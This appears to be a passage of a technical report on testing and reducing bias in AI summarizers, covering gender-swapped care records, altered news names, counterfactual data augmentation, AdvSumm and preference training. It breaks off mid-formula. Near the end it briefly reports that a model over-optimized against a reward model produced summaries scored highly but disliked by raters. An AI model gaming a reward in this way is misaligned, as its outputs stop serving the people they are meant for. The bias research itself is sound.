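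Yang and colleagues recommend comparing each altered text with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the words, because larger edits have larger effects. On two of three questions about what care a patient needed, a model's answers changed 5 or 6 per cent of the time when paraphrases altered 5 per cent of the text, and 13 or 14 per cent of the time when they altered 60 per cent. The researchers used this control to repeat an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 comparisons were statistically significant, and none of those involved gender.

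This doesn't prove that the models were unbiased. The study had only 100 cases, and paraphrasing a medical text may change its meaning slightly, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Yang and colleagues did find a gender bias, using 4,472 short biographies. Making the person female reduced the odds that the model Qwen3-32B gave to "professor" rather than "nurse" by about 40 per cent. But the model usually gave one answer such a high probability that changing the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Counting changed answers could easily miss a bias like this.

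Some of the most sensitive measures need the probabilities that a model assigns to a fixed set of answers, so they don't work for summaries. A developer can still paraphrase a care note and see how much the number of health words in the summary changes.

Making multiple comparisons also produces false alarms. If a researcher tests 1,000 words for differences between summaries about men and women at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 50 will appear to differ even if the summarizer is fair. A common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which tightens the threshold to limit the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences.

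### Gender-swapped care records

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, ran this kind of test on real care records. He started with records, written between 2010 and 2020, of 3,046 older people receiving care from a London local authority. From these, he took social workers' descriptions of each person's needs that were between 200 and 500 words long. He removed duplicates and any text that would not describe a comparable situation if the person's sex were changed, such as one that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy.

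Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to correct spelling and punctuation and then write a gender-swapped version of each text. For example, "Mrs Smith is an 87 year old, white British woman" became "Mr Smith is an 87 year old, white British man". He discarded any pair whose versions differed in the number of sentences or in the number of words per sentence, not counting gendered words. This left 617 pairs, 361 of which came from texts about women.

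Four models summarized both versions of each text: Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, and BART and T5, both released in 2019. Each model wrote summaries at six maximum lengths, for a total of 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries.

Before measuring the summaries, Rickman tested three sentiment tools on the paired source texts, which should have received equal scores. One of them, based on DistilBERT, gave significantly different scores depending on the person's gender. He dropped it because it could have made a fair summarizer look biased. The other two, Regard and SiEBERT, passed the test.

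For the topic counts, he compiled lists of words for four themes. The source texts used these words equally often for men and women, so any difference had to arise in the summaries. The table gives the totals for the two newer models:

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
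| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used 5 per cent more words about physical health, 8 per cent more about mental health and 10 per cent more about appearance for men than for women. All three differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Llama 3 showed no significant difference in any theme, in any single word or in sentiment as measured by either tool.

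Gemma's 3,702 summaries about men contained an average of 4.1 physical health words each, compared with 3.9 in its summaries about women. The difference is one extra word in every five or six summaries, which is too small for a care manager reading them one at a time to notice.

The differences in individual words were much larger. Rickman counted a word only if it passed both a comparison of totals and a regression that took account of which note each summary came from. These are some of the words that passed for Gemma:

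| Word | Summaries about women | Summaries about men |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| describe | 3,295 | 1,764 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

"Text" and "describe" are common in the women's summaries because Gemma often opened them with a phrase such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs". Gemma was more likely to open a man's summary with the man and his condition. An opening about the text leaves less room for the person's needs.

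Some pairs show how wording can make the same person seem less in need. In one, Gemma described an 84-year-old man who lived alone as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the text described the same person as a woman, Gemma wrote that "despite her limitations" she was independent and could manage her personal care. In another pair, the man's summary described a hospital admission after a fall and treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. The woman's summary mentioned the fall but replaced the three illnesses with "subsequent health complications". Rickman chose these examples to illustrate the pattern, so they don't show how often Gemma made such large changes.

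The sentiment scores are harder to interpret than the word counts. Gemma's summaries were more positive about women than about men, by 0.042 on SiEBERT and 0.007 on Regard, both of which run from 0 to 1. In a care record, a positive summary may just be one that leaves out problems, which could disadvantage women because the authority allocates care by need. The two tools also had a correlation of only 0.09 with each other, so they were measuring quite different things.

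BART and T5 showed less consistent gender differences. BART used "emotional" 33 times for women and 6 times for men. In one woman's summary, it also added that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", a sentence missing from the man's. "Unwise" appeared 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rickman points out that even one such sentence could affect how a care worker treats someone.

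He also checked whether the models had invented illnesses for one sex by searching all the summaries for 54 medical terms. He found only 18 cases in which a term had no basis in the source, 11 for women and 7 for men. Gemma's differences therefore came mainly from omitting women's conditions rather than inventing men's. In this report's terms, Gemma's summaries show inclusion bias as well as wording bias.

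Rickman used Llama 3 to produce the gender-swapped texts and then tested it as one of the summarizers. A different model would have been a better choice for the swapping, although the checks on the pairs make a serious distortion unlikely. The comparison of themes treats every word as an independent observation, but words about one illness tend to occur together and the six summaries of each text overlap, so its significance levels are approximate. The study also had no paraphrase control, but general sensitivity to wording should produce differences in both directions, and Gemma's mostly went one way. About 400 artificial case notes gave similar results, with clear differences for Gemma and none for Llama 3.

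Nobody in the study used the summaries to make decisions about care, so its warning that women might receive less help is plausible but untested. The study also tested particular versions of the models, Gemma with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion, so its findings don't show how Google's or Meta's current models would behave.

### News articles with altered names

Tests on news articles gave a different result. In *Bias in News Summarization*, Steen and Markert first showed why unaltered articles make a poor test. Of the gendered words in the articles, 62 per cent are male in CNN/DailyMail and 74 per cent in XSum. Articles that mostly mention men are more likely to be about sport, and those that mostly mention women are more likely to be about family.

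Researchers built some crude summarizers to show how bias scores can mislead. One picked three sentences at random. Another was deliberately sexist, favouring sentences about men in sports stories and about women in family stories. On CNN/DailyMail, they measured how far each summarizer's gendered words were from an even split. The random summarizer scored 0.15 and the sexist one 0.02, so the sexist one looked almost perfectly fair. Adjusting for the balance of men and women in the articles corrected this, giving the random summarizer 0.02 and the sexist one 0.10. But on the adjusted measure, a summarizer that took more sentences from sports stories scored 0.14, worse than the sexist one.

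Steen and Markert took 683 news articles in which linguists had already marked every reference to each person. They changed first names, pronouns and titles to make people male or female, but kept surnames. For their main test, they made 20 versions of each article. Half the people in every version were male and half were female, so that men and women competed for space in the summary.

The inclusion bias score compares the odds that a summary mentions a man with the odds that it mentions a woman. It is the larger odds divided by the smaller, minus 1, so zero means no bias. The seven models tested, all versions of BART, PEGASUS or Llama 2, scored between 0.00 and 0.04. A score of 0.04 could mean that summaries mention 41 per cent of one sex and 40 per cent of the other.

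A low score is only convincing if the measure can detect bias. To check this, Steen and Markert told one of the Llama 2 models to focus particularly on women, and its inclusion score rose from 0.04 to 0.71. They also had GPT-3.5 rate the relevance of the summaries, and found that altering the articles barely affected the ratings. In 100 articles they changed words such as "chairman" to match the new gender, which made no significant difference to the results.

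By contrast, most of the people the models invented were men: between 81 and 94 per cent of those whose gender could be identified, depending on the model. This is because many were politicians from the period of the articles, when men dominated politics. For example, a model sometimes restored Mikhail Gorbachev's name after the researchers had changed it.

Models fine-tuned on the standard news datasets also credited articles to journalists who had nothing to do with them. Those trained on CNN/DailyMail named CNN contributors, and those trained on XSum named BBC ones. The XSum models often began with "In our series of letters from African-American journalists", which reads like the regular introduction to a BBC column. XSum uses introductory sentences as its reference summaries, so this opening very probably came from them.

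BART trained on XSum also used "first woman" or "first female" 23 times in its summaries, but "first man" only once and "first male" never. In one case it described a woman as the first female executive of her company, which the article did not support.

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, ran a smaller version of this test on eight newer models, with one male and one female version of each article. All eight have since been superseded. The table gives three scores, for which zero is best:

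| Model | Balance of gendered words | Inclusion of people | Skew of invented people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.012 | 0.048 | 0.500 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.126 | 0.056 | 0.375 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.450 |
| o4-mini | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.314 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.421 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.259 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.379 |

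The inclusion scores are still low, although three are higher than any in the original study. The highest, 0.088 for o4-mini, could mean that summaries mention 42 per cent of one sex and 40 per cent of the other. This test used a tenth as many versions of each article as the original and has no margins of error, so these differences may be due to chance.

For the last column, Mekky and colleagues report using the original scoring method, which measures how far the invented people are from an even split between men and women. With two groups the maximum is 0.5, so Claude's 0.500 means that all the invented people whose gender the software identified were of the same sex. A model that invented a single man across 1,366 summaries would get that score, and so would a model that invented hundreds of men. Mekky and colleagues take the score as a sign that Claude struggles with factual reliability,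 but it doesn't measure how often a model invents people.

### Why the care records and the news differ

Gemma's care summaries may differ from the news results partly because the researchers measured different things. The inclusion score for news measures only whether a summary mentions a person, not what it includes about them. If the care agency's summarizer named every patient but left out every woman's pain, it would get a perfect score of zero.

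For a broader measure, Steen and Markert replaced names and pronouns with neutral markers, then tested whether they could still tell from a summary's content if the article had been about men or women. They were right about 61 or 62 per cent of the time for BART and 52 to 55 per cent for the Llama 2 models, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Summaries of articles about men and women thus differed somewhat, even though they mentioned both sexes equally often.

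The layout of news articles may also matter. Journalists put the main facts first, so a summarizer can do well by following the article's order, which leaves less room for gender to influence what it includes. A social worker's description of someone's needs has no such standard order. Steen and Markert warn that bias may be greater when content is harder to select, such as when a model summarizes several documents together.

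### Exchanging Trump and Biden

The same method can test for political bias. Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, collected 157,648 news articles from 2020 and 2021 that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They swapped the names and compared the summaries that four models wrote before and after the swap. They also replaced each man's name with Barack Obama's or George W. Bush's.

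PEGASUS, BART and ProphetNet, the three models that paraphrase, mentioned the main politician less often when he was Trump. They also used the word "administration" more often when an article about Trump was changed to be about Biden. Zhou and Tan interpret this as the models tending to present Trump as an individual and other presidents as part of a government. The summaries changed most when the article was mainly about the politician, as in coverage of impeachment.

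These differences were highly statistically significant, but with so many articles even a trivial difference would be. The paper reports the direction and significance level of each effect but not its size, so a reader can't tell whether Trump's name appeared 1 per cent less often or 20 per cent less often.

The larger difficulty is that Trump and Biden, unlike "Mr Smith" and "Mrs Smith", are not interchangeable. Changing the name in a report on Trump's impeachment produces a report of an event that never happened. Zhou and Tan replaced only names, so an article could also describe Biden as a Republican president. If a summarizer handles such a text differently, the cause may be the contradiction rather than the politician.

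All four models used the title "Vice President" more often after Biden's name replaced Trump's, even in articles from 2021, when Biden was president. The three paraphrasing models had learned to summarize from news published between 2007 and 2015, and Biden was vice president for most of that time. The title was an error in summaries of 2021 articles, but outdated knowledge explains it better than political slant does. Zhou and Tan deliberately leave open which differences between the two politicians a good summary should preserve, and they do not describe the models as anti-Trump.

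Using invented politicians would avoid the problem of outdated knowledge, but it would also remove much of what the test is meant to examine, since a model can have learned an attitude to Trump but not to someone who doesn't exist.

### Faults that the test misses

A counterfactual test compares a summarizer only with itself. The care agency's four summarizers show what this leaves out:

| Summarizer | Agreement with the editors | Gap between men and women |
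|---|---|---|
| Mentions pain for everyone | 50% | 0 points |
| Mentions pain for no one | 50% | 0 points |
| Mentions pain for men only | 60% | 100 points |
| Mentions pain at random, at the editors' rates | 52% | 20 points |

The test detects a summarizer that mentions pain only for men, but it gives a perfect result both to one that always mentions pain and to one that never does. A developer who chose between models by this test alone could pick one that leaves out everyone's pain. Detecting that omission requires comparing the summary with the source, or with a standard for what a summary must contain.

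Because the test needs matching texts, it also excludes some of the cases where bias could do the most harm. Rickman had to leave out records of domestic violence, and he notes that a summary should sometimes differ according to the person's gender. A model could pass his test and still play down a woman's account of abuse. His limit of 500 words helped keep the pairs comparable, but real care records can span decades.

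The test also can't show whether a bias came from the reference summaries or from somewhere else. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, which used matched pairs of patient descriptions, makes the same point about diagnosis. If the two diagnoses differ, the demographic change caused the difference, but the design can't show why the model responded to it. Rickman's version of BART was trained on CNN/DailyMail's bullet points, while Gemma was a general-purpose model. Gemma showed the clearer bias, which it could have acquired in pretraining or from examples that Google used later.

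## Adding counterfactual examples to the training data

Counterfactual pairs can help repair a summarizer as well as test it. If a model mentions pain more often for men than for women, a developer can add training examples in which the person's sex changes but the rest of the note and its summary stay the same. Researchers call this counterfactual data augmentation. It takes little work, because software can make the extra examples and nobody has to decide what a good summary contains. But because nobody makes that decision, the model can learn to treat two groups equally and still summarize both groups' notes poorly.

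### The original method

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, introduced the method for two simpler tasks. In coreference resolution, a model identifies which words refer to the same person, such as "doctor" and "he" in "The doctor ran because he is late." In language modelling, a model predicts the next word. The models they tested associated jobs such as engineer more strongly with "he" and jobs such as nurse more strongly with "she".

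Given a dataset D of inputs x with correct answers y, Lu and colleagues trained each model on

D ∪ {(c(x), y)}

where c is a rule that replaces each gendered word with its partner, such as "he" with "she" or "actor" with "actress". The answer y stays the same, because the pronoun refers to the doctor whether it is "he" or "she".

| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Performance before | Performance after |
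|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, 2017 model | 3.00 | 1.03 | 67.20 | 67.40 |
| Coreference, 2016 model | 2.95 | 0.93 | 69.10 | 69.02 |
| Language model | 0.054 | 0.029 | 83.39 | 84.03 |

Bias is the average change in the model's score when the pronoun changes. Performance is measured by F1 score for the coreference models and by perplexity, a measure of prediction error, for the language model. Bias fell by 46 to 68 per cent, and performance barely changed. Lu and colleagues also found that without augmentation, bias grew during training as the loss fell, as one would expect if the models were learning it from the data.

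### The method applied to summaries

In summarization, the correct answer is itself a text about the person. If a developer changed only the source, a note about Mr Smith might come with a summary that calls him "she", and the model would learn to contradict its source. The method for summaries therefore has to change both texts:

1. Take a source x and its reference summary y.
2. Swap the names, titles, pronouns and other words in the source that show the person's sex, which gives c(x).
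3. Make the same swaps in the reference, which gives c(y).
4. Discard the new pair if it makes no sense, for example because it describes a pregnant man.
5. Add the new pair to the dataset and keep the original.
6. Fine-tune the model on the enlarged dataset with ordinary imitation training.

*FairLangProc* (2025), which describes a software package for this kind of work, distinguishes two-sided augmentation, which keeps both the original and altered versions of each example, from one-sided augmentation, which keeps only the altered version. The care agency's references mention pain for 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, so swapping every example and discarding the originals would reverse the bias. Counterfactual data substitution swaps examples at random. If each example has a 50 per cent chance of being swapped, the effect is the same on average as with two-sided augmentation,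 but the dataset doesn't grow.

Changing both the source text and its summary is technically straightforward. *Controllable Neural Dialogue Summarization with Personal Named Entity Planning* (2021) describes making 4,000 extra training examples by swapping two people's names in both a conversation and its reference summary. The swaps were meant to stop the model from learning accidental associations with particular names. But the method swapped names only between people of the same gender, so it could not reduce a difference in how summaries represent men and women.

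### The new target is an average

Suppose the training data contain n(M) notes about men and n(W) notes about women, with the same mix of conditions. Editors mention pain in a share p(M) of the summaries about men and p(W) of those about women. After two-sided augmentation, the notes about men consist of the n(M) originals and n(W) swapped copies of the notes about women, which bring their references with them. The share of men's references that mention pain is now

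[n(M) × p(M) + n(W) × p(W)] ÷ [n(M) + n(W)]

The formula for women is the same, because their notes now consist of the same two groups of references. A model trained by imitation has the lowest expected loss when it reproduces the rates in its data, so this share becomes the new target for both sexes. For the care agency, the share is (100 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.4) ÷ 200, or 50 per cent.

The gap of 20 percentage points between women and men is gone, but the model still learns to leave pain out of half the summaries, when it belongs in all of them. The model now mentions pain 10 percentage points more often for women and 10 points less often for men, and its overall rate is unchanged.

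Adding counterfactual examples averages wording bias across genders in the same way. If editors use a phrase that casts doubt on the patient in 10 per cent of summaries about women and none about men, the phrase appears in 5 per cent of the new target summaries for each gender. The model learns to use it about some men when the editors would not have.

When there are more notes about one sex than the other, the larger group has more influence on the target. With 300 notes about men and 100 about women, the target would be 55 per cent. The balance can also differ between conditions. If 90 per cent of the notes about osteoporosis were about women, the target for those notes would be 42 per cent, so men with osteoporosis would be treated almost as editors treat women.

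The method has an advantage over requiring equal rates for men and women. Swapping the patient's sex leaves the recorded conditions unchanged, so the model can still mention pain more often for men if their notes record more of it.

A target of exactly 50 per cent is also fragile, because a summarizer that always chooses the more likely option can turn a tiny remaining difference into a gap of 100 percentage points. Developers should therefore check the finished summaries even if the probabilities look almost equal.

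### Why the repair can look like a loss

If the agency tests the repaired model against its old references, the model will seem slightly worse than before. Its agreement with the editors about whether to mention pain falls from 52 to 50 per cent if the models sample, and from 60 to 50 per cent if they always choose the more likely option. The expected loss also rises slightly.

Lu and colleagues expected this effect, writing that when they test on the original texts, "the alterations necessarily reduce performance". That is true of a model that has learned the original data perfectly. Real models have not, and the extra examples may help them in other ways, which could be why one of the coreference models improved slightly. A small drop against biased references is therefore no reason to reject the repair, which may have worked even if the score rises slightly.

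The agency could also add swapped copies to its test data. Half of the references for each sex would then mention pain, and the test would no longer favour the biased model. It wouldn't favour the correct model either, because a summarizer that always mentions pain, one that never does and one that mentions it only for men would each agree with the references 50 per cent of the time.

### Choosing a reference for the altered source

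The average of 50 per cent depends on pairing each altered note with the old reference. A developer has other choices, and they lead to quite different targets. The table assumes that the agency keeps its 200 original examples and adds 200 altered ones:

| Reference for the altered note | Target for men | Target for women |
|---|---|---|
| No altered notes added | 60% | 40% |
| Old reference, with gendered words swapped | 50% | 50% |
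| Old reference, unchanged | 50% | 50% |
| New reference by the same editors | 60% | 40% |
| New reference that always includes pain | 80% | 70% |

Swapping the gendered words in the original reference summary assumes that the editor's choice of details would suit a summary about a person of either sex. If the editor left out something important, the copy will lack it too.

The old reference works unchanged only if it doesn't indicate the person's sex, as in "Has back pain, lives alone." If it says "She has back pain" and the new example is about a man, a model trained on many such examples would often use the wrong pronoun.

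The agency's notes come in matched pairs, so it already has two references for what is otherwise the same note. Another option is to use whichever reference mentions pain for both versions, changing the pronouns where necessary. If the editors worked independently, at least one of the two references would mention pain in 76 per cent of the pairs, which would raise the target to that level for both sexes. This improves on the average, but someone has to know in advance that pain matters, and few real datasets contain matched pairs.

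Paying for new references can bring the bias back. If the same editors summarize the altered notes, they will mention pain for 60 per cent of the new "men" and 40 per cent of the new "women", as before. Having a model write the new references has the same weakness if the model learned from the old ones. In translation, *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) swapped the gendered words in English sentences, then used its existing translation model to produce the new target sentences. Any bias in that model's translations could pass into the new data.

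New references help if their writers follow a better standard, such as a rule that every reference must mention pain. Even then, a 10-point gap remains in the table because the agency still trains on its old references. It would have to correct those too. Once every reference mentioned pain, the agency would no longer need the altered copies to fix this bias.

### Swaps that go wrong

A faulty counterfactual pair does more damage in training than in testing, because the model learns from it. The original word list by Lu and colleagues contains some odd pairs, such as "governor" with "matron" and "tutors" with "governesses", so a story about a state governor could turn into one about a matron. English pronouns are also hard to swap, because "her" corresponds to "him" in "I saw her" but to "his" in "her book". Lu and colleagues used grammatical labels to choose between "him" and "his", and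 they left gendered words unchanged when those words referred to a named person, such as Queen Elizabeth.

These precautions did not improve the bias score. In the language model, the cruder rule, which swapped every word on the list, cut bias by 85 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the careful rule. The bias test used the crude rule, which gave that version an advantage. A developer who looked only at the bias score would have chosen the crude rule, even though it produced more false and ungrammatical text.

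Swapping other attributes is harder still. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) uses a language model to choose the best replacement from a list. The model's instructions include an example of changing the age of a "young researcher", where the candidates include "senior", which works, and "oldmen", which would produce "oldmen researcher". In languages with grammatical gender, changing one noun may also require new endings on adjectives and verbs. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) cites a method that changes these endings throughout the sentence.

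Changing summarization data also requires keeping the article and its reference summary consistent. If the software changes a man's name in the article but misses his nickname in the reference, the reference now mentions someone who isn't in the article. A model trained on many such pairs may learn to invent people.

Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, tried to make altered sentences more natural. After swapping the gendered words, they had Llama 3 rewrite each sentence with more context. They then removed the sentences with the most uncertain meaning, for example the top 30 per cent, as measured by the smaller model they were training. In five small models, they report less bias than with simple swapping and no loss of general language ability. They did not test summarization, where the rewriting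 could add a detail to the reference but not to the source, which would teach the model to make things up.

### Why framing is out of reach

Software can create counterfactual examples for sex by swapping gendered words, but political slant usually has no similar set of words to swap. "Protest" and "riot" describe different events, so replacing one with the other may make a summary inaccurate.

Swapping politicians' names often makes a text false, as it did when Zhou and Tan swapped Trump and Biden. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) avoids this by using only sentences that a new name would not make false or ungrammatical. That works for a test made of single sentences, but a whole news article normally contains many facts that are true of only one politician.

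Even a perfect swap would leave most framing in place. In the earlier example of a tax debate, the left-leaning editor kept only the left's two arguments. Swapping the party names in the article and the summary would attribute those arguments to the other party, but the summary would still omit the other two. The model would learn to prefer the left's original arguments regardless of which party made them.

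To offset that slant, the developer would need someone to write a second summary that selected the right's arguments. The developer could also change which documents the model sees. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* does this by removing some of the documents, but it uses the resulting summaries for preference training.

### Swapping words in pretraining text

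The strongest evidence that altered text can change a model's bias comes from pretraining. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) retrained a model on altered text and measured its gender bias, although not in summaries. Ladhak and colleagues' work on names and nationalities was only correlational.

The researchers used the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter sizes of OLMo 2, an open model. Its developers published its training data and intermediate versions, so the researchers could go back to an early point in training, change some of the text and repeat the next stretch. They tested the models on 783 pairs of sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The two sentences in a pair differ only in the pronoun's gender, and the model has to identify which person the pronoun refers to.

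Nadkarni and colleagues first selected pairs that the model got right when the pronoun fitted a stereotype about the job and wrong when it didn't. They then found the training documents that mentioned those jobs and changed every stereotypical pronoun to the opposite gender. They trained the model on the altered documents three times and compared it with versions retrained on the originals.

The altered text reduced the difference in accuracy between stereotypical and non-stereotypical sentences. This happened at both model sizes, for jobs associated with men and with women. The smaller model started with more bias, and its bias fell further. Because everything else about the training stayed the same, the pronouns must have caused at least part of the bias.

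The intervention lasted only 500 training steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one, early in pretraining. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect would survive the rest of training. The intervention also swapped pronouns in only one direction, so a longer one might create the opposite bias. The researchers did not check that each pronoun referred to the person with the job, so some of the altered documents probably contained errors about other people.

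Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, used two-sided augmentation throughout pretraining. They trained small models on about 100 million words and added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, which made the dataset about 59 per cent larger. A model trained on this dataset learned some aspects of language more slowly at first but nearly caught up, and its bias stopped growing in the way it had with the original text. A control model trained on the original text plus an equal number of randomly duplicated sentences had the same drop in performance but only a small reduction in bias, so the benefit came mainly from the swapping rather than the additional text.

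In another experiment, Trhlik and colleagues used Llama 3.3 to rewrite toxic sentences while keeping their meaning. This reduced bias surprisingly little, and less than deleting the sentences did. They suggest that the rewriting may have added Llama's own biases to the data, which could also happen when models write new reference summaries.

### AdvSumm

A method that alters words needs a list of words to alter. Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, avoid this by altering the numbers inside the model. They use summarizers with two parts, an encoder that turns the source into numbers and a decoder that turns those numbers into a summary. Each training step works as follows:

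1. The encoder converts the source into a set of numbers, e.
2. The decoder tries to predict the reference summary from e, and the training procedure calculates the loss, L.
3. A component called the Perturber moves every number in e by a small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the loss.
4. The decoder tries to predict the same reference from the altered numbers, and the procedure adjusts both parts of the model to reduce the new loss.

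The third step uses the formula

e′ = e + ε × sign(∂L/∂e)

where ∂L/∂e measures how the loss changes as each number changes, and "sign" keeps only whether the change is positive or negative. The model thus practises writing the reference summary from a version of the source that has become harder to use. The hope is that it will rely less on weak clues, such as what a person's name suggests about their nationality.

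Gupta and colleagues tested the method on two models, BART and Flan-T5. For nationality bias, they fine-tuned the models on XSum and counted how often a summary gave a person the wrong nationality after a change of name. For framing, they trained on the AllSides roundups in the NeuS dataset and used its measure of emotive words. They also compared AdvSumm with back-translation, which paraphrases each source by translating it into German and back while keeping the same reference:

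| Model and training | Nationality errors | ROUGE-1 on XSum | Slant | ROUGE-1 on roundups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, ordinary | 5.61% | 43.45 | 2.09 | 45.94 |
| BART, back-translation | 3.96% | 41.91 | 2.17 | 46.51 |
| BART, AdvSumm | 1.76% | 40.02 | 0.92 | 43.01 |
| Flan-T5, ordinary | 0.76% | 39.99 | 3.26 | 44.81 |
| Flan-T5, AdvSumm | 0.72% | 37.86 | 0.84 | 41.07 |

AdvSumm cut BART's nationality errors by 69 per cent and its slant by 56 per cent. Flan-T5 already made few nationality errors, so there was little to improve, but AdvSumm cut its slant by 74 per cent. Back-translation helped less with nationality errors and did not reduce slant.

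With AdvSumm, BART gave far fewer people the wrong nationality, but the relative gap between Asian and European names widened. Its error rate fell from 13.4 to 4.4 per cent for Asian names and from 7.6 to 2.0 per cent for European names. The rate for Asian names was therefore 1.8 times the European rate before AdvSumm and more than twice the European rate afterwards.

Gupta and colleagues say that AdvSumm reduces bias without compromising quality, but ROUGE-1 fell by between two and four points in every comparison. The summaries may not be worse, since XSum's references often contain facts that aren't in the article. Nobody rated the summaries, so the effect on quality is unknown.

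Readers should also treat the slant scores with caution. When Gupta and colleagues increased ε from 0.01 to 0.1, Flan-T5's slant fell further, from 0.84 to 0.45, but its ROUGE-1 score dropped from 41 to 15. A nearly useless summary can thus score as very neutral. Shorter summaries also tend to score better on this measure, and the study doesn't report summary lengths. In one example, AdvSumm reduced a report of a shooting at a Texas church to a single sentence. It invented three wounded people and left out that a member of the church's volunteer security team had shot the gunman, which could matter to readers on either side of the gun control debate.

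The comparison with back-translation does not show whether AdvSumm works better than counterfactual augmentation. Translating an article into German and back usually leaves the names unchanged, so it does little to weaken the link between a name and a nationality. A fairer comparison would have used XSum articles with the names changed and the references changed to match.

AdvSumm also leaves the editors' choices unchanged. Its formula treats the reference as a "ground truth bias-free summary", but the references are still BBC introductions and AllSides roundups. If the care agency used the method, a woman's note whose reference omits pain would keep that reference, and the model would be trained to omit pain even when the source became harder to read. At best, the Perturber would obscure the patient's sex so thoroughly that the model treated everyone alike. The model would then best match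 the agency's references by mentioning pain half the time, as with ordinary augmentation.

### Recent training on matched pairs

No one seems to have published a study in 2025 or 2026 that fine-tunes a summarizer on pairs of source texts and reference summaries after swapping a person's sex or race in both. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) has models summarize identical texts about people from different groups, but one of its remedies is to tell the models to stay close to the original wording, which involves no new reference summaries.

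The closest recent work is on open-ended question answering. For *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is male or female, or black or white. They labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, should not, or could reasonably do either. A summarization dataset would need similar labels, because a good summary sometimes depends on a person's sex.

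Demir and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This made the answers more helpful but also more biased. One cause of the bias was the scoring model, which gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white person or a man.

Researchers tried several ways of making the two versions of each prompt produce similar answers. Forcing the model to give each next word the same probability in both versions worked well on tests with fixed answers, but in longer answers the model inserted short remarks about the person's sex or race. A better method was to compare the average scores of the two sets of answers instead of their words. They rewrote the answers about men to refer to women, and the reverse, so that the scoring model could score both sets under the same prompt.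 This method got the best ratings from the language models used as judges.

Comparing average scores can also hurt the group that does better, because the correction lowers the higher average as well as raising the lower one, much as augmentation takes 10 points from the men in the care notes. Demir and colleagues combine this correction with the ordinary reward for helpful answers, which pushes both averages up. Every method they tried slowed the growth of bias during training, but none prevented it.

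## Training a model to prefer the fairer of two summaries

After counterfactual augmentation, the care agency's model was still trained to mention pain only half the time, because it was still learning to imitate the editors. Imitation training treats every reference summary as a right answer, even one that omits a woman's pain. Contrastive training shows the model a better and a worse summary of the same source and moves it towards the better one, so a person or an automated method has to decide which is better.

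### From imitation to preferences

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes two problems with training a model to imitate human-written summaries. This training doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as made-up facts, from trivial ones, such as an unexpected synonym. It also rewards the model for assigning probability to every human-written summary, including the poor ones.

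Working at OpenAI, they took 123,169 posts from the discussion site Reddit whose authors had added a short summary of their own. They first trained models to imitate those summaries, then continued in three steps:

1. Paid raters read a post and chose the better of two summaries. The candidates came from several models and from the original authors. This produced about 65,000 comparisons.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict the raters' choices by giving each summary a score.
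3. Reinforcement learning made high-scoring summaries more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitation-trained model.

Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences to the human-written references 61 per cent of the time. Summaries from a model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate human-written ones, beat the references 43 per cent of the time. The two preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, which explains part of their advantage. After an adjustment for length, the larger of these two models still beat the references about 65 per cent of the time.

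A reward model only roughly approximates raters' preferences. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized too hard against an early reward model, the summaries got worse. Eventually the model gave its highest scores to summaries that raters liked less.

### Direct preference optimization

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, a language model should be able to recognize it but shouldn't present it as true half the time.

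Their method, usually shortened to DPO, adjusts the model to make this loss as small as possible:

L = −E[log σ(β log [π(y₁|x) ÷ π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) ÷ π₀(y₂|x)])]

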